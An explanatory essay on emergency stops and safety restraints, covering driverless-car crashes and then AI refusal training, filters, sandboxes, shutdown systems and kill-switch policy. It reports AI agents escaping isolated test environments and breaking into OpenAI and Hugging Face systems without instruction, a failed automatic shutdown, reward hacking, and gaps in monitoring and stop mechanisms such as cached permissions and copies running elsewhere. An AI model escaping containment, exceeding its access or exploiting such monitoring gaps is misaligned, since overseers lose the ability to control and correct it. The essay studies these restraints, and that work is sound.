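An alcohol lock acts on a parked car, which is already in a safe state, whereas a driverless car may have to stop in moving traffic with nobody at the wheel. A badly chosen stop can hurt people.

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it has to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Some risk remains because another vehicle can still run into a stationary car. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts automated cars into levels. At Level 3, the car can ask a person in the driver's seat to take over. At Level 4, which includes the robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, nobody has to be ready to take over, so the car must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. US federal guidance in 2017 listed the minimal risk condition among 12 safety elements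 for developers to consider, but they did not have to follow the guidance.

### Knowing when to stop, and where

A driverless car can brake where it is or pull over to the kerb. Braking on the spot requires little more than working brakes. Pulling over is usually better for the traffic behind, but the software must locate the kerb and detect anyone in the way. Pulling over may therefore look safer, but it depends more on the car's perception, which may be what has failed.

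Otis's safety catch responded to a slack rope, but no single measurement shows that a driverless car should stop. The car scans its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software sorts what these sensors detect into vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and other objects. Engineers train much of this software on labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. It can mislabel an unfamiliar object with high confidence even when every sensor works properly, and the error does not set off a fault alarm.

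Making the car brake at the slightest doubt wouldn't solve this, because a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the software checks for an imminent collision ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. At 36,000 checks an hour, the car would brake hard for no reason about once every three hours. Requiring stronger evidence before braking makes false alarms rarer but delays the response to real hazards.

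### Tempe, 2018: a second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence from the car's own data:

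| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, soon predicted to stay in the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around her |
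| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | Software withheld emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | Alert sounded and software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator took the wheel at 39 mph |

No sensor or system reported a fault. The car detected the woman early enough to stop, but each time the software changed how it classified her, it discarded her earlier positions and lost track of her movement. The software also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators encountered them routinely.

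Uber built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, or braking that built up too abruptly, the software waited a second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If it still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

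The delay probably mattered, even though the software detected the danger so late. By a rough calculation, braking at 0.7 g starting 1.2 seconds before impact, with the faster build-up of braking force that Uber later allowed, would have cut the speed at impact from 39 miles an hour to under 25.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's path. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

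With both kinds of automatic braking unavailable, Uber was relying on the operator, who was alone because the company had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. For about a third of the time the car was moving, she had been looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and called her distraction a typical effect of overseeing automation.

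Uber removed the delay, let the brakes build up force faster and had the software brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. The software kept an object's earlier positions when it relabeled the object, and it allowed for people crossing anywhere. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence of whether the delay had been necessary at 45.

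### San Francisco, 2023: leaving a stop to pull over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

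Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software had lost track of the woman, misidentified the part of the car that hit her and misjudged the car's own position. The software registered a side collision. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop instead of continuing.

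Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor bump, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. But the Cruise car had already stopped, and it moved again because its software wrongly treated pulling over as safer than staying put. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have done better, a finding that is more credible because Cruise paid for the analysis and would not have welcomed it. A driver who had just seen a woman disappear in front of the car would have had good reason not to move, even without knowing exactly where she was.

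California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says this was partly because it failed to tell officials, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

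In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. The company never resumed its driverless service, so the fix was never properly tested on the road.

### San Francisco, 2025: a thousand cars asking for help

A fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, almost a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo cars stopped as they approached intersections. Others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them.

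Waymo programs its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo said the power cut produced more of these requests than its staff could handle (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). The cut also disrupted mobile phone networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), which may have made it harder for the cars to reach the staff.

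Such a system can jam quickly. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. If each needs help for 30 seconds once every five hours, two people can handle the average load. If a power cut makes each car need help once every ten minutes, the job takes 50 people. With fewer than 50, the queue keeps growing, and every car in it may be blocking a road. Like a common-cause failure, the power cut affected all the cars at once, though each was working as designed.

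Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It suspended service on Saturday evening and resumed on Sunday afternoon, after tow-truck operators had spent hours removing cars. A city official said that the cars had impeded emergency vehicles (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). Axios notes that hundreds of stopped cars could put lives at risk after an earthquake or during a fire, when far more people would need emergency vehicles.

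Waymo promised a software update to make its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures and new training for first responders. It also said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). If so, many of the requests for confirmation were probably unnecessary. But a car that asks less often will also get less help when it misreads an intersection.

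Uber's correction made its cars brake sooner, while Waymo's makes its cars stop less often. More caution would probably have helped the woman in Tempe, but it would have blocked more streets in San Francisco during the power cut. The right response depended on whether there was a person ahead, a person under the car or only a dead traffic light, so the software could choose it reliably only if it could tell these situations apart.

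### Crash rates

These failures occurred in a technology whose crash record is otherwise very good. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
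|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human crash rates as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. The result for serious injuries is based on only three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

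Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers fewer miles, 56.7 million. It found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those that caused injuries were 96 per cent less common than with human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent.

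The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies file with the federal government and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 64 of these crashes in driverless operation, and allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent.

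The IIHS found a reduction of 35 per cent in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most, and busy districts tend to have higher crash rates. Waymo's cars do seem to crash less often than human drivers, but how much less depends a good deal on how researchers make the comparison.

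Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of them. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are aboard to get hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28 per cent of crashes of driverless cars from several companies involved an injury, compared with 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone aboard, the share rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars cannot explain the drop in airbag deployments, though, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

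The human drivers in these comparisons also include drunk drivers and people in old cars. An insurance study that Waymo cites compared its cars with recent models over 25 million miles and still found 90 per cent fewer injury claims. The study accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk drivers. None of these comparisons can yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, because fatal crashes are so rare that a reliable answer would take much more driving.

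There is little sign that the cars' stops cause many rear-end collisions. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS result, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. However, Jang found that driverless cars were stationary in 65 per cent of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven cars. Some of those cars may have stopped where a human driver would have kept moving, but others may have been waiting for passengers.

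However, crash rates do not include all the harm a stop can do. A car that blocks an ambulance is not counted unless something hits it. The Cruise car's collision with a pedestrian would have counted as one serious-injury crash even if the car had stayed still after hitting her.

The comparisons also leave out freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and closed ramps. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that cars had driven into closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix.

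By late November, California had barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The state said three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. Two further recalls followed within days, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes.

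Even very cautious software will not stop for a closed lane that it does not recognise. Waymo has not finished a fix, so it has kept its cars off freeways altogether. This restraint is cruder, but it does not depend on the car recognising a closure.

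## Refusals, filters, isolation and emergency stops in AI systems

Isaac Asimov, whose science fiction robots had to obey three built-in laws, regarded the laws as ordinary safety engineering. The first forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The second makes it obey orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third makes it protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), Asimov compared such safeguards to the hilt on a knife and the safety valve on a pressure cooker. He later restated the laws as requirements for any tool, which should be safe, do its job and stay in one piece, in that order of priority. A fuse fits these priorities because it melts to protect the house.

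Asimov's fictional engineers could build the laws into a robot's brain, but nobody knows how to do that with the AI models of 2026. Each model is a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted until the model produces useful text, and none of the numbers is a rule that an engineer could read or check. Developers instead train the model to refuse dangerous requests and put separate filters around it. They also confine it to isolated environments during training and testing, and keep a way to stop it in an emergency.

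These restraints must prevent more kinds of harm now that models work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment to carry out long tasks. A chatbot mostly causes harm when people act on its answers, but an agent can break into a computer itself.

### Training a model to refuse

After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on its own answers. People, or other models working from written guidelines, score the answers. If somebody asks how to make a nerve agent, a refusal scores higher than a recipe. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many thousands of examples, the model usually refuses dangerous requests, including ones it was not trained on.

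Unlike the switch in a microwave oven's door, which breaks the circuit, refusal training only changes how likely a model is to give each answer, and the dangerous knowledge generally stays in the model. It depends on the model treating a new request like the ones it saw in training, which is hard when a poisoner and a toxicologist may ask the same question. Developers don't rely on it alone. OpenAI, for example, counts it as one part of a "layered safety stack" (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*).

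In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested refusal training against 10,000 computer-written prompts designed to draw dangerous answers out of a model. The training alone stopped 14 per cent of them. The researchers had modelled the prompts on techniques known to work, so the figure does not measure how often a model refuses people who simply ask for dangerous information.

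Developers use similar training to restrain what agents do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes training the company's models to be more honest about their actions and discouraging reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The results have been uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards. According to Reuters (September 2026), the model had fallen short in tests of whether it behaved as intended. This suggests the tests are useful, but it also means the training had not worked well enough on one of the company's most advanced models.

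A model may also run without this restraint. Models in development have often not finished their safety training, and developers sometimes deliberately weaken that training to find out the most dangerous things a model could do. During those tests, developers have to rely on other restraints.

### Filters on what goes in and out

A filter is a second, usually smaller model that reads the conversation and estimates how dangerous it is. One filter reads the request before the main model answers. Another reads the answer as the main model produces it and can cut it off partway. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. The developer can change a filter without retraining the main model, and a mistake in the main model's training doesn't automatically affect the filter.

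When Anthropic added filters in the same test, the share of prompts that succeeded fell from 86 per cent with refusal training alone to 4.4 per cent. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 24 per cent and made the system refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. An earlier version had refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Even at a rate of 0.38 per cent, a filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous requests are rare. If 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous, a filter that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones will stop 95 and miss 5 among 10 million requests. At the rate Anthropic measured, it will also block about 38,000 others, nearly all of them harmless, or roughly 400 for each dangerous request it stops. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the remaining five but block many more harmless requests.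 The designers of Uber's braking software faced the same choice between false alarms and late responses.

Filters have improved, but a determined expert can still get past them. The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tried, although one model took them about 40 times as long as another released six months earlier. Most people who want to misuse a model are not experts and may give up much sooner. The recitals of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mention several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create biological weapons.

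A filter that checks one message or action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many steps that each seem harmless. OpenAI paused its own staff's use of a model that could work for hours or days, and concluded in July 2026 that checking individual actions was no longer enough for such models. It now monitors agents in stages, starting with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). When a detector finds something suspicious, larger models examine the whole sequence of actions and any reasoning the agent has written down. OpenAI estimated in August that this monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored.

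In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its misuse filters improved. Waymo similarly kept its cars off freeways until they could recognise closed lanes. Both companies kept their machines away from a hazard because their restraints were not yet good enough to handle it.

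### Isolated environments

Developers train and test agents in isolated environments, often called sandboxes, where a model can write and run programs without reaching anything outside. The programs usually run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and network barriers block connections to the internet and the company's other systems. If an agent causes damage inside the sandbox, nothing important is lost, and the developer can delete the whole environment and start again.

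Isolation can work even if the model behaves badly and filters miss the danger, but only if the sandbox's software has no faults the model could exploit and somebody has configured it correctly. Isolating models has become harder because the newest ones are very good at finding such faults. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Unlike a fire acting on a warhead's barrier, an agent working on a task may look for gaps in its sandbox.

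The most serious known failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and had reduced their other safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

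In November, California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. No court has ruled on these allegations. But OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every training and testing run in which models used tools. If an isolated environment is not monitored, its operators may learn of a failure only from the outsiders it affects.

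The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure would be more useful if we knew how many tests the company ran. It is also unclear how similar the incidents were, because an agent briefly opening a forbidden website and an attack lasting days could each count as one incident.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that models reached real organisations during tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are three of the largest developers, and all three had relied on the same kind of restraint and found it inadequate within months of one another, so one company's carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the failures.

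After the July attack, OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It rebuilt its network controls so that breaking one part would not by itself give a model access to the internet or to other internal systems. This is defence in depth, the term that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses for the company's whole approach.

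The new controls soon had a failure too. On 20 September, monitors detected that a configuration error had given a research model limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it closed the gap.

In October, Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that the company would go further and no longer let frontier models use the live internet during training. The models instead work with a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). They can still look things up and follow links, but without a connection that might lead somewhere else. This change is closer to inherent safety than to another barrier. It is only partly like keeping a bomb's core in a separate container, because the stored copy sits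 on computers that are themselves part of a network.

OpenAI also had teams of its own models attack the barriers. The models found further weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and the company does not claim that its environments are impossible to breach. Tests like these are more useful than the ones AECL ran on the Therac-25, because the attacking models have the same skills as the models the barriers are meant to contain. But such tests cannot show that no weaknesses remain, and a later model may be better at finding them.

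Isolation is also temporary, because a model that never leaves its sandbox has little commercial use. Before OpenAI's employees may use a new model outside the research environment, the company tests whether it follows its intended behaviour and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The model then has access to the internet and company systems. AI developers give up most of the protection of isolation each time they put a model to use, much as American bomb designers lost the protection of a separate core when they sealed it into the weapon.

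### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

The September incident also tested OpenAI's emergency stop, which failed. According to the company's incident report, as described in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not end the run, which continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. The alert and the human response had both worked, so the weakness was in carrying out a decision to stop.

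In November, OpenAI described a central system for making that connection. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that it tracks every job in the company's research infrastructure that runs a model, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps:

1. The monitoring system finds a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
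2. The job next asks for output from the model, as an agent must do every time it takes a step.
3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, finds that it does not and refuses the request.

The delay arises because the software keeps a temporary record of recent permissions so that it doesn't have to check every request. A stopped job can keep using an old permission until the record expires. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate.

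If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. Like Westinghouse's automatic brake, this design is fail-safe, because a research job continues only while Control Room confirms its permission. But a fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once. The company evidently considers that acceptable for research. It has separate arrangements for the models it sells to the public, where a stop would also cut off customers.

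The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so they exclude the time taken to notice a problem. Even if the automatic shutdown had worked as soon as the alert came in September, the model would still have had internet access for up to 15 minutes. The procedure OpenAI announced in August was slower. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alert was false before they had to pause the work. By November, the company had made the pause automatic when a frontier research model reached the internet, which removed the wait for a person but not the time the monitor takes to detect the access.

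A stop also has to reach everything the agent has started. Blocking further output prevents an agent from taking another step, which is safe for most purposes, but a program it has already started on somebody else's computer may keep running. The stop works only on jobs that request permission from Control Room, so it would not affect a copy of the model running elsewhere. OpenAI has published no figures on how often Control Room has had to stop a job or has failed to, and the system is too new for its record to mean much.

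### The pauses of 2026

A company can also stop a whole line of work. OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times in 2026:

| Company and date | What stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra had dangerous hacking ability | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, from summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | To test safeguards on smaller runs first | Still on hold in late September |
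| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model's limited internet access | Until 1 October |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Start of training for its next model | To improve security and alignment; no incident prompted it | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Misuse filters not good enough | Until they improve |

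Reinforcement learning, mentioned in the table, trains a model by having it attempt tasks and making the behavior that scores well more likely.

A pause happens only if managers choose it, so it is not a built-in restraint. It is more like a railway taking a class of locomotive out of service. Pauses do show that large developers can stop expensive work and restart it without disaster, which people had reason to doubt before anybody tried. As a result of the September pause, OpenAI also decided to discard one model's training run and begin again with changes intended to make the model behave better.

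It is harder to say whether the pauses made later models safer. OpenAI used the time to move work into better-isolated environments and extend its monitoring, but the September incident came about a month after it announced the first round of improvements. The improvements may have been inadequate, or better monitoring may have caught something that would have gone unnoticed in the spring, much as radiotherapy clinics that look harder for errors report more of them.

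OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that a developer should write structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. The company calls this an aspiration and concedes that it will be difficult to make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

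### Who can stop an AI system, and what else stops

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, says that a factory can have one big switch for all its machines, but that a kill switch for AI is more "an aspiration than a reality". This is mostly because of where AI models run and who owns the equipment. A model may run on thousands of chips in another company's data centre and serve customers through networks that belong to still other companies.

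Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, sort the possibilities into levels, from the physical equipment up to the software and communications that let a model act. Their work comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At each level, somebody has technical control and could carry out a shutdown order, and that need not be the company that developed the model. Each level also offers narrow and broad ways to intervene. For a model that customers use over the internet, the choices look roughly like this:

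| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What else a broad stop affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The company offering the model | Close one customer's account | Withdraw the model | Every business and person using it |
| Network | Network operators and cloud companies | Block one internet address | Cut connections among many addresses | Unrelated traffic on the same connections |
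| Computing equipment | The data centre's owner | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the data centre | All other work in the building |

The right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, closing an account or blocking an address may be enough, with little effect on anyone else. CSET's researchers expect that stopping an agent that has left its test environment without its developer's knowledge would take several broader measures and more coordination. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them. They also need a way to check that it has worked. If California's account of the Hugging Face attack is right, OpenAI could not have identified the source for days, and no switch would have helped until it had done so.

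Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is technically trivial because "you literally unplug a cable". He thinks local measures would have been enough for the incidents seen so far, but that stopping a system everywhere in the world would be almost impossible. The difficulty is clearest with models whose developers have published their weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone can download a copy and run it on their own equipment, and the developer cannot stop them.

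Nitzberg suggests building the emergency stop into the chips. Each chip would need to receive a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working if the message failed to arrive. This design is fail-safe, and it would not require anyone to find a rogue system first. But it would make every data centre with such chips depend on one signal. A fault in the signal could take down hospitals and banks along with the AI, and an attacker could do the same by blocking it.

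An emergency stop is useless if nobody is willing to use it. Vermeer argues that companies have little incentive to do so, since a shutdown costs them money and gives competitors an advantage. OpenAI's pauses count somewhat against this, although the company paused research and not the products that earn its revenue. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School proposes that companies decide in advance how they will respond to an incident. That seems sensible for ordinary accidents. Whether an advanced AI would have reason to resist being switched off is a separate question.

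### Laws and proposals for emergency stops

In the United States, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their products. Members of Congress introduced the bill in the summer of 2026, and it was still in committee in mid-September. CSET's researchers also cite a Senate bill among recent proposals, and note that some of these would let government officials order a shutdown.

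Giving officials the power to order a shutdown goes further than requiring companies to make one possible. If a company only has to keep a working switch, it decides when to use it. The company knows the system best, but it loses money by shutting it down. Officials have no revenue at stake, but they would usually know less about what was happening and might act too late or shut down far too much.

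California has started with its own state agencies. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that his executive order of 18 September 2026 revives parts of that bill. The order directs the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up recently enacted oversight laws, and companies could eventually be required to have an emergency stop, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). The order cites, among its reasons, AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures. Five days after the order, the state named a group of experts to help carry it out, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive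 order* (2026).

California's executive order instructs state agencies and does not itself require any company to build a kill switch. It may still matter more than the bill in Congress, because many of the leading developers are based in California and the agencies can start without waiting for a vote. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) refers to advancing the "creation" of a kill switch, which is accurate because the work is still at an early stage.

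The British government has refused calls for a mandatory kill switch, which leaves emergency stops in Britain largely to the companies that run the models and the data centres. Some researchers think no single device could work as a kill switch, and if they are right, the decision is easier to defend. But companies may hesitate to use the emergency stops they have, which would be a reason to make them mandatory.

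A rule requiring an emergency stop would also need to require testing it. Before 20 September, OpenAI could have truthfully told any regulator that it had an automatic shutdown. The railway at Lac-Mégantic could also have said that its locomotives had an automatic braking device, which no inspector was required to check.

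## What the cases have in common and where they differ

OpenAI and the railway at Lac-Mégantic ran very different machines, but both had an automatic stop that did nothing when they needed it. The table compares all eight cases.

| Case | Hazard | Safe state | What the restraint depends on | Record | Residual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train and funicular brakes | Runaway | At rest, with something holding it | Stored air, and enough grip to hold the load | Clearly better than hand brakes; lives saved unknown | Lac-Mégantic, Lisbon |
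| Nuclear weapon switches | Accidental nuclear explosion | No current to the detonators, or a weapon that can no longer explode | A signal that accidents do not imitate | No nuclear explosion in 32 US accidents | Goldsboro (near miss), Palomares, Thule |
| Reactor shutdown and cooling | Melting fuel | Shut down and continuously cooled | Sound rods, water, and valves in the right position | One core-melt accident per 6,700 reactor-years | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima |
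| Therac-25 | Radiation overdose | Beam off | The program that also ran the beam | Roughly one overdose per 23,000 treatments | Six patients |
| Airliner flight software | Loss of control | None in the air | Correct sensor readings | 91% fewer fatal losses of control than the previous generation | Qantas 72, Air France 447, two 737 MAX crashes |
| Machine guards, belt interlocks, alcohol locks | Crushed hands, crash injuries, drink-driving | Machine or car that will not start | Users who leave it working | Effective in use; people disable or avoid many | Injuries at disabled guards; US belt interlock abandoned |
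| Driverless cars | Collision | At rest, in a suitable place | Recognising what is around the car | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Waymo) | Tempe, two incidents in San Francisco |
| AI systems | Misuse, and agents that break into computers | Model halted | Training, filters, sound isolation, and somebody noticing | Too little data for a rate | Hugging Face attack, failed shutdown in September 2026 |

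The cases differ in the quality of their records as well as in their results. Airbus and Waymo can calculate accident rates per flight or per mile. For weapons, the only record is a list of accidents, and for factory guards it is inspectors' estimates.

A safe state that is easy to reach does not guarantee a good safety record. A machine tool is safe once it stops, yet people often disable its guards. Airliners have one of the best records in the table, even though they have no safe state within reach during flight. That limitation probably helped, because designers had to plan for faults in the air instead of relying on a shutdown.

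### Why the restraints failed

In these failures, the restraint often did what it was designed to do, but that was not enough or was the wrong thing in the situation. Few of the failures began with part of the restraint breaking, partly because redundancy and fail-safe design catch most simple breakages before anyone gets hurt. Several of the accidents had more than one cause.

In nearly every case, the design relied on a wrong assumption about operating conditions. The automatic brakes at Lac-Mégantic would have engaged only if air had leaked faster, Fukushima's generators depended on the site staying dry, and Boeing's software was safe only if pilots recognised a fault within seconds. Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Often somebody already had evidence that the assumption was wrong. Engineers had measured the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods in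 1983, and one of Boeing's own test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator. In both cases, the people who could have changed the design did not act on the evidence.

In other accidents, protections that looked separate depended on the same thing. At Goldsboro, a single fall from an aircraft operated most of the switches. At Fukushima, one flood disabled both the power supplies and the leak detector. Ice froze two of the three vanes on the Lufthansa aircraft near Bilbao. The Therac-25's safety checks ran inside the program they were supposed to check. Lisbon's funicular had two ways of applying its brakes if the cable failed, but both relied on brakes that were too weak without the cable.

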